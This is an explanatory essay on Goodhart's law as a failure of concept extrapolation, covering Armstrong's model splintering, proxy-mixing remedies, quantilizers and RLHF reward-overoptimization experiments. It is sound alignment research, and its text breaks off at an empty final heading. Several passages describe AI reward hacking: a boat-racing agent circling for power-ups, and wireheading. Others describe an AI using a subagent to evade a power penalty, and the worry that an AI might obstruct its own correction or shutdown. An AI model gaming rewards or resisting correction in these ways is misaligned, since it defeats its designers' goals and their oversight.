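# Goodhart's law as a failure of concept extrapolation

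## Goodhart's law and Armstrong's account of it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking a goal once somebody starts optimizing the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The social scientist Donald Campbell made much the same point about social indicators, arguably earlier.

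The law matters in AI because designers can rarely write down what they want. They train a system on something they can measure, such as approval clicks, a score or a set of labelled examples. The measurable stand-in is the proxy, and what the designers want is the intended goal. Optimization pressure is how hard the system searches for states or outputs that score highly on the proxy. (There is a further gap, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) stresses: errors in training mean that a model may not satisfy even the objective its developers specified.)

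People use the name "Goodhart's law" for two claims of different strength. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, separates them in *All I know is Goodhart*. On the weak version, the proxy differs from the goal, so maximizing one will not quite maximize the other. On the strong version, maximizing the proxy achieves less of the intended goal than some default behaviour would have. Armstrong's example is a nail factory run by an agent that maximizes the number of straight pieces of metal. As the agent gains control over the world's metal production, the number of metal pieces keeps rising while the number of nails falls sharply. The strong version is the worrying one, and it doesn't follow from the weak one.

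### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts Goodhart failures by mechanism into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types. Height as a proxy for basketball skill can illustrate all four.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. In the simplest model, M = G + noise, where M is the measure, G is the goal and the noise is normally distributed. Selecting for high M selects partly for high G and partly for positive noise, so G will predictably fall short of M. If G is also normal, and both G and the noise have mean zero and the same variance, then a measured value of 10 gives an expected G of only 5. Height, for example, is an inexact measure of basketball ability. A random seven-footer would probably play well but not well enough for the NBA, and a 6-foot-3 player has won the league's award for most valuable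 player. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. The effect is mild, because in the simple model expected G still rises with M. Picking the top scorer therefore remains the best choice, and only the weak version of the law applies.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the world into a region where the old link between proxy and goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 foot 11, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. In the first, the relationship is the same everywhere, but people learned a simplified version that works only in the range they observed, as when they fit a straight line to a short stretch of a curve. In the second, the relationship itself changes, as when wind exceeds a gauge's design tolerance and the readings become biased downwards.

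A toy example of Garrabrant's shows how more optimization can make things worse. Suppose proxy and goal are correlated across a set of points, all of which lie inside a disc centred on zero. Some number of points are drawn at random, and the one with the highest proxy value is chosen. At first, drawing more points improves both the proxy and goal values of the chosen point. With enough draws, the chosen point sits at the edge of the disc where the proxy is at its maximum and the goal is back to zero. The correlation is real among ordinary points, but it doesn't predict the goal's value at that edge.

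Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. A coach who notices that tall teams win might put the players in high heels, which makes them taller but doesn't help them win. This failure doesn't occur if the coach picks tall players instead. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. For example, college players exaggerate their height because scouts prefer tall players. These mechanisms often operate together, and an adversary can exploit any of the others.

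### Splintering and extrapolation

Armstrong approaches the same problem through concepts. His premise, stated most plainly in *Reward splintering for AI design*, is that labels such as "happiness" or "human being" mostly describe bundles of correlated features, and that these features don't always occur together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, illustrates this with death. Doctors could once define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain reliably followed. Medical advances mean that they no longer always do, so a police AI that still used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons.

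Armstrong and his collaborator Rebecca Gorman use four terms for this, all based on the idea of a world-model. A world-model describes how the world works and the features that appear in it.

- Model splintering is the breakdown of features or concepts in the move from one world-model to another.
- Value splintering, or reward splintering, occurs when a value, goal or reward function stops being valid because of model splintering.
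- Concept extrapolation is the remedy: it carries an old feature or concept across that break, so that it still applies in the new world-model.
- Value extrapolation is the special case in which the thing carried across is a value, preference, goal or reward function.

The best-known example comes from a 2022 post in which Armstrong explained the idea to several audiences. In the example, a superintelligent AI learns its goal from videos of happy humans. The reward functions "make humans happy" and "make videos of happy humans" both fit the videos. They give each training video the same score, so more videos of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

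For a weak system the difference hardly matters, because the practical way to get a video of a happy human is to find a happy human and film them. A powerful system can manufacture the videos directly, in enormous numbers, which scores higher on the second reward than looking after anybody would. The search for a high score therefore leads to situations where the two rewards disagree. The proxy is one of several rewards that fit the training data perfectly, so the data don't show which reward to follow in those situations. This is the central step in reading Goodhart's law as a failure of concept extrapolation.

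How bad this is depends on how many other descriptions there are and how hard the right one is to find. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong grants that the video-making goal will always fit the data best. He expects the intended goal to rank close behind, because a system with a decent model of the world could connect the videos to actual happy people far more easily than to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He calls this a strong belief that he has not proven.

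The 2022 post also applies the idea to attainable utility preservation, a safety method that Alexander Turner and colleagues developed to stop an AI from gaining too much power. Its penalty is the sum, over a set of auxiliary reward functions, of how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each one compared with doing nothing. In typical situations, this sum matches the ordinary notion of power quite well. Armstrong managed, "with some difficulty", to construct a situation in which the AI used a subagent to get around the penalty. The formula was a proxy for power, and it stopped matching the concept in an extreme case. Constraints that designers add to contain Goodhart effects can fail in the same way.

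This account is spread across several texts. The 2022 post never mentions Goodhart's law. Armstrong made the link explicit in 2020, in "Extremal Goodhart", the third part of his series *If I were a well-intentioned AI*. Using a running example about cancer surgery, it argues that a powerful optimizer is one of the easiest ways to reach extreme proxy values and very different worlds. A longer post on model splintering from the same year supplies the general theory. Franklin and colleagues later list Goodhart's law among the problems to which concept extrapolation applies. They explain it through the regressional type, in which selecting for a proxy also selects for the gap between proxy and goal, even though the theory fits that type worst.

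### The formal version

Armstrong writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is a set of features, E is the set of environments in which the model is supposed to hold, and Q is a probability distribution that describes how the features are related. For an ideal gas, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and amount of substance, E is the range of ordinary conditions, and Q is the ideal gas law.

A refinement M* of a model M covers everything that M covers, perhaps with more features or environments, and predicts at least as well. In Armstrong's *model splintering formalism*, a refactoring of a reward R defined on M is a reward on M* that agrees with R wherever the two models overlap. The refinement splinters R if there is no unique natural refactoring, meaning that several reasonable versions of R fit the old cases but differ on new ones.

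He illustrates this with two kinds of imaginary object borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that stay dark at night, and bleggs are blue, furry eggs that glow. Suppose the reward counts rubes, and the original model identifies them by colour. A richer model also has features for shape, texture and glow, so the reward could now count red things, smooth things, cubes, dark things or any weighted mix whose weights sum to one. As long as the world holds only standard rubes and bleggs, all of these give the same count, so adding features has not by itself caused any splintering. The counts differ once a furry red cube appears, because it is included among the red things but not the smooth ones.

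One of the mixes Armstrong considers is

reward = cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red.

The proxy gives an ordinary rube 1 + ½ + ½ − 1 = 1 and a blegg 0, exactly as the human supervisor would, even though it has the colour backwards. A system that only sorts objects would never reveal the mistake, but one with a paintbrush can paint every cube blue and score 2 for each. The proxy takes its highest values outside the training environment, so optimizing it pushes the system towards situations it wasn't trained on.

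The weak point of Armstrong's definition is the word "natural". Without it, every refinement would splinter every reward, because "count all red objects except this one" also fits the old data. Armstrong admits that the definition, which relies on simplicity and on how much error one is willing to tolerate, contains many "caveats and weaselly terms". Daniel Filan pressed him on this in the AXRP interview, using the example of the Bitcoin blockchain. It gets longer every day, so every day brings a situation that no past data cover, and a perverse extrapolation could flip all values at some chosen length. Armstrong agreed that splintering in this sense happens constantly. He would discard such flips partly because they are complex, but mostly because nothing in human values, or in what people want their values to be like, resembles them. This seems reasonable, but it means that knowledge about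 human values has to come from outside the formalism. Armstrong also said he did not know whether the formalism was useful except as a thinking tool.

### Which Goodhart effects the account covers

Extremal Goodhart fits Armstrong's account directly. In both of its forms, two functions agree over the observed range but diverge outside it, and selecting on the proxy leads outside that range. The match isn't perfect, because Manheim and Garrabrant assume that the goal has a definite value in every state. When a wind gauge breaks, for example, it is still clear what wind speed means. In Armstrong's harder cases, the goal may have no settled meaning in the new world. For example, it may not be settled whether a being with no continuity of experience would count as happy. He thinks people will have to choose an answer to such questions because there is none to discover.

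Causal Goodhart partly fits Armstrong's account. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes an AI police officer rewarded for enforcing the law. During training, the law is fixed or changes for reasons unrelated to the AI. Once the AI is powerful enough to influence the law, its own policy splits "enforce the law" into the law's content and its enforcement. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* similarly treats the weird solutions that optimizers find as both extremal and causal Goodhart. But Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal effects can occur without uncertainty or misunderstanding. Building many windmills in one place can slow the wind there even if the builder understands every concept correctly.

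Whether adversarial Goodhart is a failure of extrapolation depends largely on how the adversary works. An adversary that drives a system into unfamiliar states is exploiting such a failure, and a better grasp of the intended goal would help. But understanding the goal would not remove the incentive to game the measure. Colonial officials in India supposedly offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras. The officials could have understood that they wanted fewer live snakes and still had no way to tell a wild carcass from a farmed one.

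Armstrong's account mostly doesn't cover regressional Goodhart, which requires only a noisy measure and a choice among familiar options, not a new environment or a change of concepts. A commenter on *Reward splintering for AI design* raised a related doubt. If features apply by degrees, the commenter argued, a plan can match something desirable at 84% and something undesirable at 52%, creating a conflict without any shift in distribution.

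Another commenter questioned the link between splintering and distribution shift, arguing that a system can leave its training distribution without splintering, which requires a learning system to revise its own model. For example, a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs using only black cats and white dogs, and so went by colour, would fail on a white cat. The white cat is outside its training distribution, but the classifier's features and probabilities are the same as before, so it has not revised its model.

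Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since lessons from one situation might well carry over to the other. The commenter answered that it matters for prevention, because one case requires controlling the environment, or an alarm when it drifts, while the other requires changing the learning system. They agreed that the responses may be much the same once things have gone wrong.

Armstrong has a good case on the definitions. His *model splintering formalism* counts a move from a training environment to a wider test environment as a refinement, even when the features stay the same, and he told AXRP that a car in a new colour and a revolution in physics sit on one continuum. But in the cat example, the human observer has the refined model, with shape and colour as separate features. The classifier has only colour, so it has no second candidate for what "cat" might mean and detects no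 conflict. This matters especially for Goodhart's law, because optimization pressure changes the world whether or not the optimizer updates its model of it. A safeguard that triggers only when a system detects its own concepts splintering would miss the cases in which the system never had the concepts.

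## Armstrong's remedies and the arguments over them

Armstrong divides concept extrapolation into two stages. A system first generates several candidate goals that fit its training data, then chooses among them or combines them. In the example of the videos of happy humans, the first stage succeeds if the candidates include both "make humans happy" and "make videos of happy humans".

Armstrong told AXRP that the first stage is the bigger challenge, though many people concentrate on the second. He thinks most of the work is done once a system has narrowed its goal down to either happy people or videos of them, because its designers can then say which they meant or let it hedge. Ordinary machine learning rarely gets that far, because most methods produce one candidate and ensembles produce a few. Bayesian methods cover a huge number, but only because somebody supplied a prior in advance, which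 Armstrong considers a bit of a cheat.

The problem is difficult partly because the data allow many candidate features. In Armstrong's example, each image shows two stacked digits, either two zeros or two ones. People see the top digit and the bottom digit as the two features, but a classifier could just as well use the upper left curve of one zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments. Unlabelled images help narrow the candidates by showing which features vary independently in practice. If many of these images have a zero above a one, then top versus bottom is the useful distinction. Without such images, there is little reason for a system to list the two digits as separate features.

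For the second stage, Armstrong calls the obvious method, asking a human, a "practical stopgap" for current systems and expects it to fail eventually, although people often assume it is his plan. His alternatives include extrapolating human feedback into some idealized form and using people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about what their preferences should be. He also hopes to rule out some candidates by formula, and gives 40% odds that a formula could identify wireheading, in which a system takes control of the measurement of its reward. He doesn't know which of these methods would work best and thinks people will have to find out by experiment.

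### Mixing the candidates

One option that needs no human answer is to maximize a conservative mix of the candidates, such as

R = log R₁ + log R₂.

Suppose R₁ counts happy lives and R₂ counts videos. To use invented numbers, the AI has a budget of 100, a happy life costs 10 and a video costs 0.01. An AI that maximizes the plain sum R₁ + R₂ buys 10,000 videos and no lives, because videos are cheaper. The log mix falls to minus infinity if either count is zero, and it peaks when the AI spends half the budget on each, buying 5 lives and 5,000 videos.

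The logarithms serve two separate purposes here, and *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) provides a way to tell them apart. Armstrong imagines a robot on a row of three squares. It earns a reward for each turn it spends on either the left square or the right square, but it cannot find out which one is rewarded. If it assigns a 50.1% probability to the left square, its best policy is to go left and stay there forever. Someone who cared only about the right square, but didn't know in advance which way the odds would tip, would also approve of this policy, because going back and forth wastes turns in the middle. Maximizing a single candidate reward is therefore not always a mistake, even when it looks like a Goodhart failure because a tiny difference in probability has made the other candidate irrelevant.

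Armstrong concludes that people fear Goodhart effects because they know things about their goals that this problem leaves out. He gives four conditions under which they need not worry unduly:

- The AI maximizes the probability-weighted sum of the candidates, not just the likeliest one.
- The ideal goal is among the candidates, and its complexity doesn't count against it.
- The candidates are on a common scale, so that one that is merely easy to satisfy doesn't attract all the effort.
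- If the ideal goal has diminishing returns, the AI takes them into account.

He thinks the second is the hardest to ensure, which again puts the weight on generating candidates.

The plain sum of lives and videos fails the last two conditions. The third is easily met by dividing each count by the most that the budget could buy. The sum then comes to 1 however the AI splits the money, so the AI is in the robot's position, and the slightest difference in probability would make it spend the whole budget on one of them. Only diminishing returns produce a balanced outcome. Armstrong shows the same thing with the robot, which keeps returning to both squares forever if the reward for a turn on a square shrinks very slowly with the number of turns already spent there. The log mix therefore makes a substantive assumption about value, which Armstrong defends by remarking that a universe with twice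 as much friendship but no fun is not as good as an ideal one.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the argument about the robot assumes the robot cannot learn more about its goal. When it can, committing to the most likely candidate is almost always worse. Armstrong agreed.

Hedging also wastes resources. In the example, half the budget goes on videos that nobody wanted. With a hundred unrelated candidates, the right one would get 1%. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, raised this problem in response to Armstrong's earlier proposal in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019). Dai argued that an AI with a permanently fuzzy goal could waste an astronomical amount of resources on values that people might have had but don't. It might also obstruct people who tried to settle their own uncertainty, since they would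 then want to change its goal or shut it down. Armstrong replied that the fuzziness would never fully go away, and that a known loss can be better than the likely failure of maximizing the wrong thing. This is a reasonable answer on waste, especially if extra resources matter less and less, as Armstrong believes, but it doesn't address the obstruction.

A stricter conservatism would maximize whichever candidate scores worst. Armstrong argues against this in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), because such an AI might sacrifice almost everything else for an infinitesimal chance of improving the worst score. He adds that any good reason for using the minimum is also information that designers could build into a weighted sum. A commenter objected that worst-case reasoning is right when an opponent chooses the conditions, as when someone lays mines along a vehicle's possible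 routes. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, once claimed that Bayesian uncertainty beats regressional Goodhart, but retracted this in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. Armstrong accepts that no weighting helps if an important variable is missing. If an AI's target mentions only world GDP and human survival, no function of those two will make it optimize for happiness.

Daniel Filan's blockchain example is a harder case for mixing. One candidate goal is for a bank balance to always be high, and another is for it to be high until the blockchain reaches a certain length and low after that. Beyond that length, no outcome satisfies both goals.

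Armstrong conceded on AXRP that conservative mixing doesn't work for strictly opposed goals, and called it "more a placeholder than a full method". A goal of making paperclips combines easily with human flourishing, because an AI can provide some of each, but a goal that values suffering does not. He defended the method by arguing that a real reversal of someone's preferences should leave some trace beforehand, such as a stated plan to cash out. He also argued that odd candidates tend to cancel out, because for each one that reverses a value, another doubles it.

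Giving the flipped candidates little weight works for an ordinary average. With 98% of the weight on a value X, 1% on −X and 1% on 2X, the average is 0.99X. It doesn't work for the log mix, because a negative number has no real logarithm, whatever its weight. The AI would have to discard the flipped candidates before mixing the rest, which again takes outside knowledge of human values.

### Preserving the features of success

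Another of Armstrong's remedies uses the side effects of past successes. In his running example, an AI that has to cure cancer is trained on operations in which surgeons cut out growths, with each operation scored by how many cancerous cells remained. The AI can copy the surgeons and use a scalpel, which is safe but not much better than the best human work. It can cut out the growths far more effectively with a laser. Or it can dissolve the patient in acid, which gets rid of all the cancer. The laser and the acid are outside the training distribution, so a simple ban on novelty would exclude both.

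To distinguish them, the AI can look at what else accompanied high scores. Patients whose operations went well tended to survive and to live for some years. They also thanked the surgeon, paid more tax and were more prone to dementia, simply because they lived longer. Laser surgery can keep this bundle of features mostly intact, whereas acid destroys it. Armstrong therefore wants the AI to maximize the score while keeping the features of its outcomes close to those in the training data. (The KL penalties that developers use in training language models are similar in spirit.)

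One simple way to do this is to maximize

score + α log Q,

where Q is the probability of the outcome's features under the model from training, and α sets how much unfamiliarity counts. The scores and probabilities in this table are invented, and the last three columns give the totals for different values of α.

| Method | Score | Q | α = 0.1 | α = 5 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalpel | 80 | 0.5 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 66.1 |
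| Laser | 95 | 0.1 | 94.8 | 83.5 | 48.9 |
| Acid | 100 | 10⁻⁹ | 97.9 | −3.6 | −314.5 |

With α = 5 the AI picks the laser. With α = 0.1 it picks the acid, and with α = 20 it goes back to the scalpel. The laser wins for any α between about 0.27 and 9.3, but this range is fairly wide only because acid has such a small Q. If the model gave the acid outcome a probability of 0.05, the range would shrink to between 7.2 and 9.3. If the model left out survival, acid might look as normal as the laser, and then no value of α would make the AI pick the laser.

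Armstrong's 2020 formalism contains a different formula, (max R − R) × log Q, where max R is the highest reward in the training environments. This appears to be a mistake, because at the maximum reward the first factor is zero and even the most bizarre outcome gets no penalty. If the maximum is 100, the scalpel scores −13.9, the laser −11.5 and the acid 0, so the acid ranks first. Above the training maximum, both factors are negative and their product is positive, so stranger outcomes score higher. Armstrong suggests a sum as an alternative, but it seems to reuse the multiplied term, which would leave the same problem. Adding α log Q directly avoids it.

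Armstrong recognizes that preserving every feature would be too restrictive, even with a sound formula. The AI would make sure to cause some pain, keep the risk of dementia up and prod patients to say thank you. If time is one of the features, everything after training counts as abnormal. He suggests adding more positive and negative examples and letting chosen features vary freely. People could also say which features they value and which the AI may ignore. Even then, the AI should improve a valued feature only until the features that normally occur together start to separate. For instance, it should reduce pain but stop well short of keeping patients drugged and blindly cheerful. Since people are often wrong about their own preferences, he would start with small changes and get feedback as the changes grow larger. These remedies rely heavily on human feedback, which he regards as a stopgap.

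### Caution when the reward splinters

Armstrong also proposes that the AI act normally as long as all the natural versions of its reward agree, and become more cautious the more they diverge. Divergence is also a good time to ask a human, since feedback is too slow and expensive to request constantly. Asking helps when people know what they want but haven't described it in enough detail. If their preferences are undefined, the AI has to either resolve the ambiguity another way or avoid such situations.

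He contrasts this with quantilizers. A quantilizer chooses at random from the top fraction q of actions instead of taking the single best one. As q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer, and at q = 1 it acts randomly. In *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* (2020), Armstrong argues that there is no principled way to set q. He sketches two possible relationships between q and true performance. In one, performance collapses if q falls below a certain point. In the other, q can safely go much lower, and needs to be below that point. Designers can't work out the real relationship without a full definition of the goal, so they don't know which case they are in.

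Charlie Steiner, who has written a series on Goodhart's law and value learning, says quantilizers avoid adversarial examples, which are unusual inputs that score highly for the wrong reasons. But quantilizers perform weakly, because a random pick from the top 20% of actions, or even the top 1%, will make little progress on problems that people find hard.

Pessimistic agents have a similar problem. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that maximizes its worst-case expected reward over a set of world-models. A parameter β controls how pessimistic the agent is by changing the size of the set. Cohen has acknowledged that if β is high enough for people to be confident that the agent is safe, the agent might always defer to its human mentor, which would make it useless.

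A possible answer to the complaint about q comes from *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, which proposes setting q from a generalization bound, a mathematical limit on how wrong a learned function is likely to be on new cases. The system would then optimize less in unfamiliar territory. This is close to what Armstrong wants, and his own rule also has settings, since somebody has to choose the error tolerance in his definition of splintering and decide how cautious the AI should become.

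In 2019, Armstrong proposed a way an AI might learn the right amount of caution. A robot in a grid loses 1 point for each turn before it reaches a flag, and 100 points for running over a baby. It avoids the baby but crushes some vases, which its designers also valued but forgot to mention. Armstrong wants the robot to treat the baby as one example of things it shouldn't crush. If it estimates that one in six unfamiliar objects matters, and that crushing one that matters loses 10 points, then its expected loss on a nine-turn route over two unfamiliar objects is 9 + 10 × 2/6, or about 12.3 points.

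People tend to underestimate how many things they care about. In the example, they value one object in three, but they first estimate one in twelve. After some breakages they raise this to one in nine and then to one in six, where they stop. The robot can extrapolate from this pattern of corrections to one in three. The same route then has a penalty of about 15.7, so the robot chooses another that risks only one object. This is a more definite basis for caution than an arbitrary q, but the evidence comes from earlier mistakes, so the method suits cases where those mistakes are tolerable.

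Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of advanced AI, is cautiously optimistic that a system could detect when its candidate goals conflict, but much less sure what it should do next. An image classifier can show people pictures and ask which they meant. In a more advanced AI, the conflict may be between two abstract concepts that no human understands, and Byrnes doesn't know how to write code that would ask about them. One solution is to make the AI want to find out what the human wants, but the AI would then rely on that motivation to check the motivation itself.

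Armstrong has two partial answers. The first, a conservative mix, requires no question but fails for opposed goals. The second is that people could try to interpret the AI's concepts in human terms and give it their interpretation as labelled examples. This works only if people understand the concepts well enough to label examples, which Byrnes doubts. One commenter warned Armstrong that measures of uncertainty prevent many kinds of failure but cannot guarantee that an AI will notice every bad situation in advance. Armstrong answered that detection is a matter of degree, and that he was more interested in how an AI could handle such situations by itself.

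### Whether there is a true goal to miss

Armstrong denies that there is a single true human value function, although saying that a proxy misses the intended goal seems to assume that such a goal exists. In his view, people have fragments of values that they formed in particular situations, and these often contradict each other. He wants extensions of these fragments that are adequate and survivable from a human perspective. His favourite example is the path from the statement that all men are created equal to votes for women. He sees a fairly straight line between them, even though the result contradicts what the statement's writers intended. He told AXRP that because there is no ideal target, no theory guarantees that extrapolation will succeed or that it will fail.

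Steiner also rejects the idea of "True Values", and argues that most Goodhart failures can be identified without it. OpenAI once trained an agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding its score. The agent drove in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the race. Its designers wanted it to finish and were wrong about what it would do, which is enough to call it a failure without a complete account of their values. Other failures violate meta-preferences about how an AI should interpret people, as when a system treats "good" as whatever gets a human to click a button. Steiner's view makes the task easier in one way, since an AI can avoid failure without discovering anyone's true values.

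It also makes generating candidates harder. In a comment on Armstrong's 2019 proposal, Steiner warned that considering more models of human beings is not enough. The model that best predicts a person may be a microscopic physical one that contains no intentions and so gives no useful account of what the person wants. The AI would therefore need to judge its candidates on more than their predictive accuracy.

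The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), shows that Goodhart's law depends on few assumptions about value. The paper builds on a model in which the world has several features, resources are limited, and the proxy depends on only some of the features. If an optimizer converges on the state with the highest proxy value, every feature that the proxy leaves out falls to its lowest possible level. Otherwise the optimizer could raise the proxy further by taking resources from one of those features.

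In one of Neth's examples, the features are happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative. Resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and true value is x + y. Maximizing x alone leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is a loss for a world that starts with 3 of each but a small gain for one that starts with 2 of each. Maximizing a proxy therefore doesn't always do harm. Neth's condition for harm is that some feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. The condition requires only a ranking of states, which may be incomplete, so someone who agrees with Armstrong that there is no single true value function can still accept it. The result concerns the long run and doesn't show how soon things get worse.

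Neth also considers stopping the optimization when things start to get worse, and using several proxies instead of one. Stopping depends on people noticing the decline, which may be delayed or have another cause. Several proxies can still leave out something that nobody knows how to measure. The log mix has the same limitation. If none of its candidates depends on beauty, maximizing the mix still drives beauty to zero in Neth's model.

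## What happens to the true goal as optimization increases

Researchers need to score the true goal repeatedly as they increase optimization pressure to find out how soon performance on it starts to decline, and collecting that many human judgments is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a model in place of human judges.

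The experiment was based on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to score highly on the reward model, which serves as a proxy for people's preferences. The researchers replaced the people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They could then optimize a proxy as far as they liked and check the gold score at every stage.

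They optimized the chatbot's answers in two ways, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself in many small steps. For both methods, KL divergence measures how far the answers have moved from those of the starting model. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the optimized system gives more answers that the starting model would rarely give. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives about 6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

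### The measured curves

With both methods, the gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting model's average gold score to zero. The gold scores then fit two simple formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly further optimization eats into the gain. The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β with a gold score of α²/4β. It is back to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it looks like this:

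| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The decline takes an enormous number of samples because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. If α is 0.75 and β is 0.3, the peak comes at d ≈ 4.5, or about 20 nats, with a gold score of 1.34. (The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably doesn't hold for very small amounts of training.)

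Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they had already seen.

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores and a smaller β. More training data also helped, although proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the chatbot mattered less than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter chatbot started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

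Developers often subtract a penalty proportional to KL from the reward, to keep the chatbot close to its starting point. In this experiment the penalty acted like early stopping. Training settled at a smaller KL, but the gold score at any given KL was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a KL penalty limits how far a system moves from its starting point but does not steer it in a better direction. Armstrong intended his penalty on unfamiliar outcomes to do more, by making the AI choose the laser over the acid.

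The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train a chatbot on people's comparisons in one step, so there is no explicit proxy score to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged whether each model's summaries beat reference summaries. The win rate rose and then fell as KL increased, and runs with loose KL limits peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement learning formula fit the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fit about equally well. These data support the rise and fall more than either exact formula.

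The true goal can also follow other patterns as optimization increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. This proxy still ranks the answers correctly, so optimizing it does no harm.

### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues interpret their curves with Manheim and Garrabrant's four types of Goodhart failure. For the regressional type they give an exact formula. If the proxy is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, then among answers with a proxy score of x, the expected gold score is

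E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

This holds exactly if X and Z are both normally distributed, and approximately if the noise stays within a narrow range. With zero means and equal variances, the expected gold score is half the proxy score, as in the simple model of a noisy measure. If the noise has three times the variance of the gold score, the expected gold score is a quarter of the proxy score. The fraction is always positive, so with this kind of noise, the expected gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but doesn't fall.

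The observed fall therefore needs another cause, which could be extremal Goodhart or noise that breaks the formula's assumptions. Gao and colleagues think it is mostly extremal. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy might reward length without limit, and optimization would then produce answers far longer than any in the data. On this reading, β mostly reflects extremal failures, and regressional failures show up as the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score. Causal failures would look much like regressional ones. The researchers expected no adversarial failures because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warn that their laws may break down for models that can.

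The extremal reading fits Armstrong's account well, but the shape of the curve doesn't prove it. Noise alone can cause a fall in true quality, as an example adapted from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy measures quality exactly, except for ordinary answers (those with true quality between −1 and 1), where it adds normal noise with mean 0 and variance 4. Answers that score above 1 on the proxy have an average true quality of about 0.74, but those that score above 3 average only about 0.34, because most of them are ordinary answers with lucky errors. (Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit as the cut-off rises, but it should be 1, because the best of the ordinary answers clear the cut-off most easily.) No concept breaks down here, so only a more accurate measurement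 would help, not a better extrapolation of "quality".

Retraining offers a way to tell these explanations apart. Gao and colleagues considered splitting a distance d into k rounds of d/k, with a new proxy in each round trained on the chatbot's latest outputs. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining adds βd log k, which counteracts the β term but does not change the α term, so it should reduce extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart. The formula can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, because it would then imply unlimited gains.

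Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, later tried four rounds of retraining with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero at KL values above about 200. By the fourth round it stayed positive, although improvements levelled off after three rounds and a little overoptimization remained. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but retraining on only the newest comparisons also prevented the collapse, even though the proxy then had no more data than in the first round. This suggests that it matters which answers the data cover, as the extremal explanation predicts. The experiment doesn't test the formula itself, because the chatbot went back to its starting point before each round.

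### How far to optimize

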